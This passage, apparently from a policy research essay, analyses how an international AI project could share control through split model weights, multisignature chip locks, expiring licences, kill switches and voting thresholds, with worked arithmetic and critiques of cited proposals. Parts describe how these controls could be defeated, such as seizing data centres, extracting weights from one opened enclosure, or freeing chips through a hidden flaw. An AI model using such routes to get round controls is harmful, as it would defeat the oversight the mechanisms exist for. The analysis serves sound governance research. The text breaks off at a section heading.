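Suppose the original training took three months on all the project's chips. With its half of the chips, the United States could train a similar model from scratch in six months. Nobody has measured how much having half of a large model would help. If it saved 40 per cent of the training, as the mismatched parts did in the easier of Long's two repair tests, the job would take 3.6 months. Splitting the model would give the other founders a few months to notice and respond. If the chips were spread evenly over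 nine countries, one country would need 27 months to train the model from scratch, so the distribution of chips matters more than how the project splits the weights.

The changing matrices would be more useful against spies. If a foreign intelligence service stole one part from Canada this year and another from Germany the next, the two parts would not match. The founders could also run each part on protected chips, so a government would have to break into its own chips to read even the part it holds.

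MacAskill's footnotes suggest another way to combine these ideas. Each founder would own a fraction of the project's chips and could destroy them if it thought the others had broken the agreement. If every site held a full copy of the model, destroying one founder's chips would only reduce the project's capacity. But if each founder held the only copy of its part of the model, any of them could disable the model for everyone by destroying that copy too. However, an accident or attack at one site could do the same.

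### Doing without the weights

A member may not need the project's weights. Long and colleagues accept that anyone with the code, the data and enough chips can train an equivalent model. A joint project could keep its code and data secret from the public, but many of its researchers would come from member countries and know its methods. Retraining also takes less compute as algorithms improve. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, a model that would take one country 27 months to reproduce with today's methods would take nine months with next year's.

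A member with access to the model could also collect many of its answers and train its own model to imitate them. Long and colleagues mention earlier research that copied translation systems this way, and other work that recovered a layer of a commercial language model through its ordinary interface. The project could limit how many questions each member asked and watch for suspicious patterns, but members would have joined largely to use the model. Members could also ask the model for help in designing a better one, and splitting the weights would not limit what they did with the advice.

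Retraining a frontier model takes an enormous number of chips, and building a successor would probably take more. A member that could not start a large training run without the others' approval would find both very difficult, even if it knew all the project's methods.

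## Shared keys for chips, data centres and model access

A joint project could design its chips to run large jobs only when enough members approve, so that no member could start a large training run alone. Members would approve jobs with digital signatures, which banks and software companies have used for decades. It is much harder to make chips that still require the signatures after a government has taken over the data centre.

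### Signing a job

A digital signature uses two related keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to everyone. To sign a document, a computer reduces it to a short number called a hash, which changes unpredictably if anyone alters the document. The computer then combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the document.

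A toy version of RSA, a widely used method, shows how this works. The public key is the pair of numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the document's hash is 4. The signer raises 4 to the power of 7, giving 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the power of 3 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, matching the hash. If a forger changed the document so that its hash became 5, the check would still give 4, which would no longer match. A forger could work out this private key by factorising 33, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, which are far harder to factorise.

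With multisignature approval, a chip stores the public key of every member and does not act until it receives valid signatures from enough of them. Each member keeps its own private key and nobody assembles a master key, whereas under Shamir's scheme someone has to rebuild the secret key to use it and could keep a copy. Each signature also covers only one document, so nobody can reuse the approval of one job for another.

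*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this method as a shared "start switch" for AI. Chips would begin a large job only when all the parties had signed it. The parties might be regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and they could veto training runs and risky uses of finished models. The paper compares this to permissive action links, the locks that prevent one person from arming a nuclear weapon alone.

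Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think that only extreme risks might justify it. Shared keys would make it harder for one party to act alone, but would also give every party with a veto enormous power over technical progress. The parties would also need to know enough about a training run to judge it, although some details would be secret. A zero-knowledge proof might solve this by letting a developer prove one fact, such as that a run stays below a limit, without revealing anything else.

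The nuclear comparison is imperfect because a training run lasts months, during which developers repair faults, change settings and restart. If the signatures covered the exact program, every change would need a new round of approval. If they covered only a general description, the developer could do a lot that the members had not considered. Members could compromise by approving a week's work at a time on a named group of chips.

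### A lock inside the chip

A signature check is useless if the chip's owner can remove it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design called the flexHEG that is meant to prevent this. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could inspect and encrypt it. If anyone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of its secret keys and could also blow thousands of microscopic fuses, permanently disabling the AI chip.

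The guarantee processors could keep a signed record of how much computation went into a model. The record must list each chip separately to avoid counting work twice, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) explain in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If the chips passed on only a running total, the first chip would add the 3,000 it received to its own 2,000 and report 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000. With an accurate record, a developer could prove that a model had taken fewer than 10^27 operations without revealing the exact number, the code or the data.

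The members would need to change the rules as AI changed. A guarantee processor would accept new software only if enough of the governments on its list had signed it. In Petrie and Aarne's procedure, the processor calculates the hash of the update, ignores signers who are not on the list, checks the other signatures and counts each signer only once. It installs the update when the count reaches the required number. An update could change that number or the list of signers, so the governments that controlled the first updates could use them to keep control of later ones.

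Owners might refuse an update that restricts them. To prevent this, the processor could stop the AI chip if the owner has not installed a new version in, say, three months.

### Verifying, enforcing and licensing

A flexHEG set up only for verification would let owners use their chips however they liked and prove some facts about that use to others. Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give governments no new coercive power. An owner could refuse to prove anything, and other countries would then have to respond by ordinary means, such as ending chip sales.

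The same hardware could also enforce rules. Every chip, including those obtained by smugglers or terrorists, might block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model passed safety tests. Whoever wrote the rules would have real power, though they would have to apply the same rules to everyone. They could still target one country. Aarne and Petrie note that a rule could slow down a type of chip that mainly one state uses. Such rules could not ban some harmful uses, because a chip does the same calculations whether its owner is looking for a software flaw to repair or to exploit.

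Operating licences, like the monthly ones in the earlier example, would give an enforcer the most new power, because the issuer could disable a particular user's chips without sending anyone to the data centre. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses a similar system, called offline licensing, for cases where the risks are high or governments do not trust the user.

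Designers could limit this power. If a licence from any one of several governments were enough to keep a chip running, the chip would stop only if all of them refused. Chips could also have permanent permission to do small jobs and run models the authorities had already approved as safe. A hospital could keep using its approved model while governments argued about frontier training, and a threat to withhold licences would be much less frightening. Petrie and colleagues warn that permanent permissions would be technically very difficult, because nobody could reliably force owners to fix a loophole in them later.

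The hardware could also make it hard to revoke a country's access to a model. A developer could lock a model to protected chips in another country. That country could then use the model in private and keep it indefinitely, but could not remove its safeguards. This would protect members of a joint project from a deployment body that favoured its allies when granting access. However, nobody could withdraw a model that later proved dangerous.

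### Whether members would keep the agreement

Aarne and Petrie built a simple formal model of whether two rival powers would keep an agreement to restrain AI. They give the status quo under the agreement a value of 1. If one side secretly breaks the agreement, a race begins, and its expected value for that side is:

W × (1 − d) × p

Here W is the value of winning, d is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and p is the chance that the side that broke the agreement first wins if there is no catastrophe. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0. Keeping the agreement is better if the result is less than 1.

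Aarne and Petrie assume that winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo and that a race has a 10 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe. The agreement then holds if the first side to break it has less than a 74 per cent chance of winning, which they round to 75 per cent in their main text. At 75 per cent, breaking the agreement is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 1.0125 times the status quo, slightly more than keeping it. For the agreement to hold at that figure, the risk of catastrophe has to be at least 11.1 per cent.

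The appendix also makes a more serious mistake when it says that keeping the agreement is always better if d is greater than 1/W. The correct threshold is 1 − 1/W. The two are equal when W is 2, which may be why the mistake is easy to miss. If winning is worth four times the status quo, the appendix puts the threshold at a 25 per cent risk, when it should be 75 per cent. The formula therefore makes agreements look much too safe when governments badly want to win.

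The result also depends heavily on the model's assumptions. The table starts from a case where the side that breaks the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning, then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Risk of catastrophe needed to make keeping the agreement worthwhile |
|---|---|
| Original values | 11% |
| The agreement itself leaves a 5% risk of catastrophe | 16% |
| Losing is worth half the status quo | 20% |
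| The first to break it has a 95% chance of winning | 30% |
| Winning is worth twice the status quo | 33% |
| The first to break it has a 55% chance of winning | None |

Aarne and Petrie admit that equating losing to a rival with a catastrophe is unrealistic, because governments would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Their value for winning is a compromise. A government that valued territory and resources in proportion to their size might put it between 2 and 10, while one that mainly wanted to keep what it had would put it close to 1.

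Aarne and Petrie base the 10 per cent risk on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. They assume that the risk would be higher without coordination. But governments would act on their own estimates. With the original values, a government that put the risk at 2 per cent would break the agreement.

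Suspicion could also undermine the agreement. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent and the other values stay the same. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to a government if its rival keeps it too, but only 0.3 if its rival has already broken it. Breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 if the rival keeps it and 0.6 if both break it. A government would then do better to break the agreement if it thought the chance of its rival doing so was above 25 per cent, even though it would prefer that both kept it.

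### When one state escapes the rules

The last row of the table shows how valuable fast detection is. If the other side noticed cheating quickly and responded, the cheater would gain little advantage, and the agreement could hold even if nobody feared a catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie therefore think an agreement based only on verification would probably be more stable than one enforced by the chips, because under verification alone a country that caught its rival cheating could immediately drop its own restraint.

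Rules enforced on chips would keep restricting honest countries even after another country had escaped them. If one state secretly found a software flaw that let it free a very large number of its chips, every other state's chips would still obey the rules. If changing the rules required every government's signature, the cheating state could block an update releasing those chips. Aarne and Petrie fear that even the possibility of this could make enforced rules unacceptable to many important states.

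Verification alone would leave every country with a large stock of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, they could all start racing at once. Enforced rules would slow this down, because most states could not quickly remove the restrictions on their chips.

Aarne and Petrie think that a shared international project would not need flexHEG, because its members could watch the work directly without having to protect separate secrets. The members would use it mainly to check that nobody was developing frontier AI elsewhere. This makes sense if the aim is to discover what the project is doing, but watching would not stop a host government that had decided to take over the data centre.

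### Kill switches and spread data centres

The kill switches in Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan would let each founder stop the project's data centres but not use them for its own ends.

The plan does not specify how the switches would work. The simplest version would be a command sent from abroad, but a host that had seized the building could disconnect the cable. Petrie and colleagues point out that a chip's owner can block any signal to stop, so the only reliable remote off-switch is a licence that expires unless the founders renew it.

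With three-month licences, the United States might have nearly three months after a seizure before the chips stopped. It needed 3.6 months to replace the half it lacked in the earlier example of a model split among members, so it could do most of that work in time. With daily licences, it would have a day at most, but a communications failure or an absent official could then shut down the whole project. Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through data diodes, which let information in but not out, so that the deliveries would not create a new way to steal the weights.

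The AI researcher Lukas Finnveden has suggested the variant mentioned earlier, in which each member could destroy only its own chips. One government could not then shut down the whole project, whether by mistake or to blackmail the others, unless it held the only copy of part of the model. If a member's chips were on its own territory, it would not need a remote switch, because it could send people to cut the power or smash the machines.

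This variant gives the smaller founders much less protection against the United States. If the eight other founders destroyed the half of the chips on their territory, the United States would still have the other half. They could improve their position by also owning half the chips in the American data centres, protected by licences that only they could renew. If the United States seized those data centres, it would keep a quarter of the project's computing power instead of half. That might still be enough to run a great many copies of a finished model.

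Some proposals would give rival powers a way to stop each other's AI development even without a joint project. In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), the idea that countries can deter each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centres. Aarne and Petrie compare it with a mutual veto, in which each bloc of countries could disable much of the others' AI computing power by withholding licences. They call the veto less explosive, "both literally and figuratively", and do not expect countries to use it often. Its main purpose would be to give lagging countries some leverage to make the leader slow down or share its technology.

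A 2026 proposal, "Multi-Sovereign MAIM", would give every participating state the means to halt dangerous development. This would help smaller countries most, since they could not on their own credibly threaten to sabotage an American or Chinese project. But states would disagree about what counts as dangerous, and some would be tempted to call a rival's project dangerous because it was ahead. Governments would probably halt development by mistake or for their own advantage more often as more of them gained the means to do so.

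### What a host could do by force

If a host government's soldiers take over a data centre and order the staff to keep it running, the chips work only until their licences expire. After that, the government has to break into the enclosures, forge the signatures or find other chips.

The number of enclosures the government has to open depends on its goal. Aarne and Petrie explain that training a new frontier model would require many unlocked chips, but extracting a powerful finished model might require only one. The government could then run the model on ordinary chips, which have no guarantee processor. A lock strong enough to prevent a huge training run may therefore be much too weak to protect the weights. Splitting the weights among members would help, because breaking open one enclosure would then reveal only part of the model.

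Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, expects that governments with specialised laboratories could open and alter individual chips but would find it uneconomic to do this to thousands. A flaw planted during design or manufacture is a more serious danger because it would affect a whole production run.

To catch such flaws, Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors from several countries examine a random sample of finished chips, perhaps one in a thousand. If someone had tampered with 1,000 chips, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 per cent. For 100 chips it would be less than 10 per cent, and for a single chip 0.1 per cent. The inspections would therefore be fairly good at catching attempts to build a secret training cluster, but poor at catching attempts to steal a finished model.

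### The internet's root key

The internet already depends on a key that several people control together. The domain name system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Since 2010, a chain of digital signatures that begins with a single root key has let computers check that those translations are genuine. ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in security devices at two sites, in Virginia and California.

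About four times a year, volunteers from several countries join ICANN staff at one of the sites for a ceremony, which ICANN streams online. They use the root key to sign the working keys that the company Verisign will use over the next three months. Each site has seven volunteers, and at least three must take part to activate the device that holds the root key. The device should erase the key if anyone tampers with it. Seven other people hold shares that protect the key's backup, and any five of them can help to recover it.

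The system has worked for more than 16 years, which shows that an international group can reliably share a key that matters to nearly everyone. But in February 2020 the lock on a safe failed, which delayed the ceremony for a few days while a locksmith drilled the safe open. Two months later the pandemic prevented the volunteers from travelling, so some sent ICANN the keys to the boxes that held their access cards and watched remotely. The staff signed nine months' worth of working keys instead of three, in case they could not meet again soon.

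ICANN handled that emergency openly, with the volunteers' agreement. But the volunteers shared control mainly by being there in person, and they gave some of it up so that the system could keep working. The members of an AI project would face similar pressure if their licences were about to expire and half the signatories were unreachable. They might issue longer licences, which would give the host more time to use the chips after seizing them.

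The root key is also weak evidence that shared keys can resist force. Both sites are in the United States, and the volunteers' access cards are kept in boxes there, so the American government could probably seize everything it needed to use the key. It would gain little, because the seizure would be public and network operators around the world could stop trusting the key, but a stolen AI model would keep working even if nobody trusted the thief. AI projects would also need approvals far more often than four times a year.

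### How soon the hardware could be ready

Ansari rates 20 ways to control AI hardware on a scale from usable now to speculative. Data centre inspections and chip export controls are already usable. Software that checks a chip's approximate location by timing its replies to trusted computers nearby could be ready fairly soon. FlexHEG, built-in off-switches and secure counting of a chip's operations all need more research and development. Ansari gives the lowest rating to multiparty control of training runs, the start switch that Sastry and colleagues proposed, because nobody has built a prototype. Designers would still have to decide how to manage the keys and what should happen when a signatory does not reply.

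Ansari concludes that the mechanisms international treaties need most are the least mature. The review cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread. If the companies had started in December 2026, the chips would have been widespread by mid-2032 at the earliest. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips with built-in flexHEG would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones in frontier development, which from the same start date would be the second half of 2030 at the earliest.

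Adding protection to existing chips would be faster. Petrie and Aarne think seals, locks and cameras that reveal tampering could be ready within one to three years. Ansari argues that revealing tampering is the right standard for international agreements, because inspectors do not need perfect locks if they can find evidence of cheating afterwards. That evidence may be enough to discourage a country from cheating in secret, but it would do little against a host that openly seized a data centre, because the other members would already know. To guard against a seizure, the members would need enclosures that disabled the chips before anyone could break in.

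Manufacturers already sell small security devices with the highest US government rating for resisting physical attack, but AI chips are harder to enclose. A single chip can produce up to 1,200 watts of heat, so the enclosure has to let the heat out without giving an attacker a way in. O'Gara and colleagues list protection against attackers as powerful as governments among the problems that still need research.

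Ansari describes an alternative that would build thousands of tiny off-switches into each chip, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. Each would need its own licence check and about 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand of them would use only about half a per cent of the 80 billion transistors in an Nvidia H100. Ansari doubts that such small circuits would have enough room for good defences against physical attack.

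Governments may also lose the power to require these controls before the technology is ready. Insisting on a lock in every new chip will become harder if China or other countries learn to make comparable chips. A joint project that began before secure chips were available would have to rely much more on where it put its data centres and who could physically destroy them.

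## How many members it takes to act or to block

Members who share a key, a licence or a vote have to decide how many of them must agree before the project can act. If the number is low, a few members can misuse the project, and if it is high, a few can stop it from acting. Shamir noted in 1979 that giving a veto to every member of a mutually suspicious group can paralyse the group. A threshold between these extremes can let a large majority act and a large minority block an action.

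### The arithmetic

Under a k-of-n threshold, any k members can act. Members who refuse can block action only if fewer than k others remain, so the smallest blocking group has n − k + 1 members. Under a 6-of-9 rule, blocking takes four members, because three refusals would still leave the six needed to act.

Aarne and Petrie put the number of votes needed to block at n − k, where n is the total number of votes and k is the number needed to act. This is one too few. Suppose a change to the rules needs 67 of 100 votes. Their formula gives a veto to a state with 33 votes, but the other states have exactly 67 and can outvote it, so the state needs 34 votes to block.

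The threshold also limits how many states can each have a veto. If blocking takes 34 of the 100 votes, three states can't each have one, because they would need 102 votes between them. Raising the threshold to 68 would lower the number needed to block to 33, so three states could each have a veto. Five states could each have one only if the threshold were at least 81.

A threshold should be more than half the members, because under a 4-of-9 rule two separate groups of four could sign contradictory orders. Members who cannot be reached count as refusing, so if three of nine founders lost their keys, a 6-of-9 rule would give each of the remaining six a veto.

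### Who could decrypt the weights

"Intelsat for AGI" proposes that any six of the nine founders could together decrypt the weights. Each founder counts equally, even though the United States would own far more of the project than the others. The five founders in the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of mainly English-speaking countries, would need at least one of Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea to join them. Those four could block decryption by refusing together.

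The United States would have no veto, since any six of the other eight founders could decrypt without it. If it found this unacceptable, the founders could adapt another of Shamir's ideas, giving more important people more shares. For the company whose cheques need three shares, he suggested giving the president three, each vice-president two and each ordinary executive one, so the president could sign alone.

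The founders could give the United States three shares and each of the others one, for a total of 11, and require eight to decrypt the weights. The United States would still need five other founders. Without the United States, all eight of the others would have to agree, so it could block decryption with the help of just one of them. The extra shares would greatly increase its power to stop the project from using a model, but would not make it any easier for the United States to use the model for its own ends.

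### Who could win a vote

In Forethought's plan, countries would vote in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the eight other founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Another 10 per cent would be reserved for countries in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 per cent in stages to new members, including companies, but companies would get no votes.

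The United States could make ordinary decisions alone, but major ones need two-thirds of the votes. If countries bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points to make a major decision. The other founders could only just provide them, because all nine founders together would have 67 per cent.

If companies bought the 23 per cent instead, only 77 per cent of the equity would carry votes. The United States would then have 67.5 per cent of the votes (52/77). That is just over two-thirds, so the United States could make every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. Most companies worth more than $1 trillion are American, and the US government could encourage them to buy.

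Unsold equity presumably carries no votes, so the United States could start with 67.5 per cent of the votes. That two-thirds majority would let it amend the treaty in its own favour until other countries had bought more than 1 per cent of the project.

The draft treaty also leaves unclear whether countries in good standing could vote with their 10 per cent if they had not joined the project. The table shows how much this matters. Its figures for the Five Eyes are based on an equal split of the eight smaller founders' 15 per cent, since the plan does not specify one.

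| Equity that carries votes | United States | Five Eyes | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52.0% | 59.5% | 67.0% |
| All except the 10% for countries in good standing | 57.8% | 66.1% | 74.4% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 77.3% | 87.0% |
| Only the founders' equity | 77.6% | 88.8% | 100% |

Under Forethought's plan, the nine founders together would hold 67 per cent of the votes. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong mistakenly attributed that share to the Five Eyes alone and complained that they could become a permanent world dictatorship. The underlying worry is reasonable, because the United States might reach two-thirds without the rest of the Five Eyes.

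As another safeguard, the plan's main text requires at least two-thirds of the founders to agree to any major decision. The United States would need the support of five other founders, no matter who bought the equity. But the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes, even for amendments and enforcement. Leaving out the founder requirement is probably an oversight, since the appendix is supposed to spell out the same plan, but it would remove the most reliable limit on American power.

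Without that safeguard, the founders' shares of the decryption key would protect them better than their votes. The United States could win a vote to release a model's weights and still be unable to decrypt them. It could amend the treaty to require the other founders to hand over their shares, but they could refuse.

The treaty could also require major decisions to have the support of two-thirds of all the equity instead of two-thirds of the votes. The United States would then always need other countries' support. However, if companies owned 23 per cent of the project, countries with just over 10 per cent of the equity could block any major decision.

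### How Intelsat handled a dominant member

The original Intelsat had a simpler way to stop its largest member from acting alone. Its interim rules kept the threshold for important decisions 12.5 percentage points above the largest member's vote, even as that member's share changed (*Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, UK Treaty Series, 1966). If "Intelsat for AGI" used this rule and the United States had 67.5 per cent of the votes, a major decision would need 80 per cent.

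Under the interim rules, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 if members had not decided within 60 days on certain matters, such as the choice of satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 per cent of the votes. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision, but not block it permanently if the United States persuaded those three countries.

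Under the permanent agreement, reproduced in the United Nations Treaty Series (1981), the board could make an important decision if at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes approved it, or if all but three of the governors did, however few votes they had. A member with the maximum of 40 per cent of the votes therefore could not pass a decision alone. It could keep the others from reaching two-thirds, but it needed three allies to block a decision under both rules.

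A board of nine founders could copy this rule by requiring six members, all but three, to agree to decrypt the weights.

### Good requests and bad ones

A simple calculation shows how the voting threshold affects which requests are approved. Suppose nine members vote independently on requests to use a model. Each has a 90 per cent chance of approving a proper request and a 30 per cent chance of approving an abusive one, perhaps because the developer has disguised it or offered something in return. These figures are invented, because nobody knows how governments would vote.

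If each member approves with probability p, the chance that at least k of the n members approve is:

Σ C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, added up for every i from k to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i members from n, so C(9, 6) is 84. The chance that exactly six approve an abusive request is 84 × 0.3⁶ × 0.7³, or 2.1 per cent. Adding the chances that seven, eight or nine approve brings the total to 2.5 per cent.

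The table also shows what happens if five of the members always vote together, as the Five Eyes might, and the other four vote independently. The bloc as a whole has a 90 per cent chance of approving a proper request and a 30 per cent chance of approving an abusive one.

| Approvals needed | Refusals needed to block | Proper requests passed, all independent | Abusive requests passed, all independent | Proper requests passed, bloc of five | Abusive requests passed, bloc of five |
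|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 99.9% | 9.9% | 90% | 30% |
| 6 | 4 | 99% | 2.5% | 90% | 23% |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 0.4% | 90% | 10% |
| 8 | 2 | 77% | 0.04% | 85% | 2.5% |
| 9 | 1 | 39% | 0.002% | 59% | 0.2% |

With independent members, the 6-of-9 rule works well, while unanimity would block most proper requests. But if five members vote as a bloc, an abusive request is nine times as likely to pass under the 6-of-9 rule. The bloc needs only one more approval. If the bloc has a 0.3 chance of approving the request, and so does each of the other four members, the request passes with probability 0.3 × (1 − 0.7⁴), or 23 per cent. Requiring eight approvals would bring this back down to 2.5 per cent, but any two members could then block a proper request.

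Even a small chance of approving an abusive request matters if members vote often. Suppose the developer hides one abusive job in each week's requests, and the members judge each job afresh. With independent members and a 6-of-9 rule, the chance that at least one such job passes within a year is 74 per cent. A 7-of-9 rule reduces this to 20 per cent but blocks about one proper request in 19, which may be acceptable if the developer can resubmit the request with a better explanation.

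### Rules that need every signature

In an appendix, Aarne and Petrie examine how governments might agree on rules for flexHEG chips, which would accept new rules only with the right signatures. In their basic design, a small group of "approvers", probably major states or blocs, must all sign each change. Smaller states could act together as one approver.

Unanimity makes it hard to use the rules against anyone in the group, but it also means that a new safety rule must satisfy the approver most willing to take risks. Suppose five approvers agree on how dangerous a kind of training is, but disagree about how much danger is acceptable. One would ban the training if its chance of causing a catastrophe reached 1 per cent, and the others would ban it at 2, 5, 10 and 30 per cent. Under unanimity, the training would stay legal until the risk reached 30 per cent. If any four could ban it, the limit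 would be 10 per cent, and if any three could, 5 per cent.

Adding approvers can raise this limit but never lower it, and it also slows agreement. If the chips instead forbid the training unless every approver signs, the most cautious approver decides, and the training cannot begin until the risk falls below 1 per cent. Requiring unanimity makes the chips' starting rules harder to change, so those rules matter as much as the number of signatures.

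The alternative is to let a large majority change the rules. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to resist this because the others could unite against them, for instance to make the leading AI developer share its technology. Each major state would therefore probably demand enough votes to veto changes. But states might accept majority rule if they were unsure who would lead, since any of them might later need protection from the leader.

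The number of signatures needed could also depend on the change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a large majority for replacing the whole system and a smaller one for adjusting a setting within an agreed range. For example, a simple majority might be enough to set the training limit anywhere between 10^26 and 10^27 operations, while a limit outside that range would need more signatures.

Changes to the list of signatories need the strongest protection. Under a two-thirds rule, six of nine governments could remove the other three, and four of the remaining six could then remove two more. Requiring every government's signature to remove a signatory would prevent this, but a government that had broken the agreement could then block its own removal.

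### Expiring rules and hostage-taking

Chips would stop working if their owners let the current version of the rules expire. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the earliest versions might last only a month, in case they contained mistakes. Later versions could last longer, unless AI began to change so fast that the rules needed frequent revision.

If every approver had to sign the next version, any one of them could shut down all the chips by refusing until the current version expired. It could use this threat to demand money, technology or political concessions. The threat would be especially serious from a state that had secretly freed its own chips, because the shutdown would affect only its rivals.

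Requiring fewer signatures to extend the old rules than to adopt new ones could prevent a small group from causing a shutdown. If all nine approvers had to sign new rules but any five could extend the old ones, at least five would have to refuse an extension to cause a shutdown. If any one approver could extend the old rules, all nine would have to refuse.

Making extensions too easy creates another problem. Suppose all nine approvers agree on stricter rules, but one of them secretly signs an extension of the old version and keeps using it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed.

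Requiring a majority for extensions would make this cheating harder, but it would bring back some risk of hostage-taking. With three approvers, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Aarne and Petrie note that some people might welcome this leverage if it led to fairer sharing of the benefits or greater safety.

Chips could also prove which version they were using and block a return to an older one. A state could still claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and use them in a secret data centre. Approvers could also each keep their signing key inside a protected device that numbers everything it signs and would not sign two versions that could be in force at the same time. Researchers have yet to work out the details of this device.

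The kill switches in "Intelsat for AGI" could also let one country coerce the others. If each founder could use its switch alone, keeping the data centres running would effectively require all nine to agree, even though decrypting the weights requires only six. Suppose each founder had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of using its switch, by mistake or to win a concession. The chance of at least one shutdown during a 90-day training run would be 1 − 0.999⁸¹⁰, or about 56 per cent.

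The project could instead require four founders to use the switch together, the same number needed to block decryption. Accidental shutdowns would be very rare, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea could still stop the project without help from the Five Eyes. But if one of them sided with the United States, the other three would need another ally.

### Guaranteed computing

Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each approver stop the whole AI industry, on the grounds that decisions about such a dangerous technology should need everyone's consent. This would be easier to accept if the veto covered only chips used for AI research. Chips that ran finished models for hospitals or power grids could operate under separate rules that never expired but prevented their use for research.

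Permanently allowing small computing jobs and approved models could serve the same purpose more generally. Aarne and Petrie call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights, because no later rule could forbid small jobs or censor small models everywhere. When the current rules expired, the chips would follow the baseline instead of shutting down.

With a generous baseline, the approvers might not need a system for extending old rules. Majority voting would also be more acceptable, because an outvoted state could reject the new rules and fall back on the baseline. Major states would probably still object to being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

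### Rules that can only loosen

Governments could also try to limit what future rules may contain. They might forbid any rule that unfairly disadvantages a particular state, but "unfairly" would be very hard to define precisely enough for a chip to check.

A ratchet, under which rules can only become more permissive, would be easier to create because designers would only need to let chip owners decline new versions. Owners would then install a version only if it let them do something they wanted. Nobody could later add a rule that forced them to report to a foreign government, or a licence that a rival could withhold.

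The same protection would stop governments from responding to new dangers or making owners fix security flaws. Aarne and Petrie think a ratchet would make most sense after a major AI incident, if governments agreed that the danger was real but disagreed about how large it was. New chips could at first block all computing jobs above a moderate size. Governments could then add exceptions as they learned which kinds of work were safe, starting with data centres that only run approved models.

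Even very strict starting rules would weaken as algorithms improved, because a ratchet would prevent governments from lowering the limit to compensate.

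## Whether separate bodies stay independent

A blocking group can stop a decision only if its members are willing to refuse. Bloc voting weakens this protection. Separate organisations can also lose their independence if they strike deals with the developer, all rely on the same AI, are all run by the same governments, or are absorbed by a common coordinator.

### The same governments on every board

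In *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006), the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that politicians are usually more loyal to their party than to their branch of government. When one party holds both Congress and the presidency, its legislators have little reason to obstruct their own president. Madison expected members of Congress to defend Congress against the president, but the branches compete in this way only when different parties hold them. NYU Law's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* describes the paper as a challenge to constitutional orthodoxy.

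Several famous cases fit this argument. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* notes that the Watergate, Church Committee and Iran-Contra investigations all took place under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. The House of Representatives has impeached three presidents, one of them twice, and the opposing party controlled it every time. But Elinson, in *The Merits of Faction*, doubts that divided government is enough to make Congress check the president. Having different people in control of each body may be necessary for independence but not sufficient.

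In a joint AI project, governments would take the place of parties. Suppose nine governments each have a seat on the boards of the developer, the deployment body and the inspectorate, and each board decides by simple majority. The same five governments could then control all three. If 27 governments each held one seat instead, controlling all three boards would take 15 of them.

Countries that are not part of the developer would be especially useful members of the inspectorate because they would have the most to lose from a takeover. They would also have more reason to steal the developer's secrets or to obstruct its work to win concessions.

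The boards could also use different voting rules. If the founders of "Intelsat for AGI" voted by equity on the developer's board but had one vote each on the inspectorate's, the United States could hold a majority by itself on the developer's board but would need four allies on the inspectorate's. In an abstract on the Election Law Blog, the legal scholar Stephen Gardbaum extends the argument about parties to other forms of government and adds that the voting method affects which parties hold power.

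Some powers need not depend on a majority. In Germany, a quarter of the members of parliament can require parliament to set up a committee of inquiry. A similar rule would let any three of nine governments order an inspection, whereas MIRI's draft requires the Council to agree unanimously to an inspection at short notice.

If members also committed their contributions several years ahead, no government could quickly cut the inspectorate's budget after an unwelcome finding. But a country that supplies the others with chips or military protection still has influence over their votes on every board, so the inspectorate needs enough members that can oppose the strongest one without serious harm to themselves.

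### Deals with the developer

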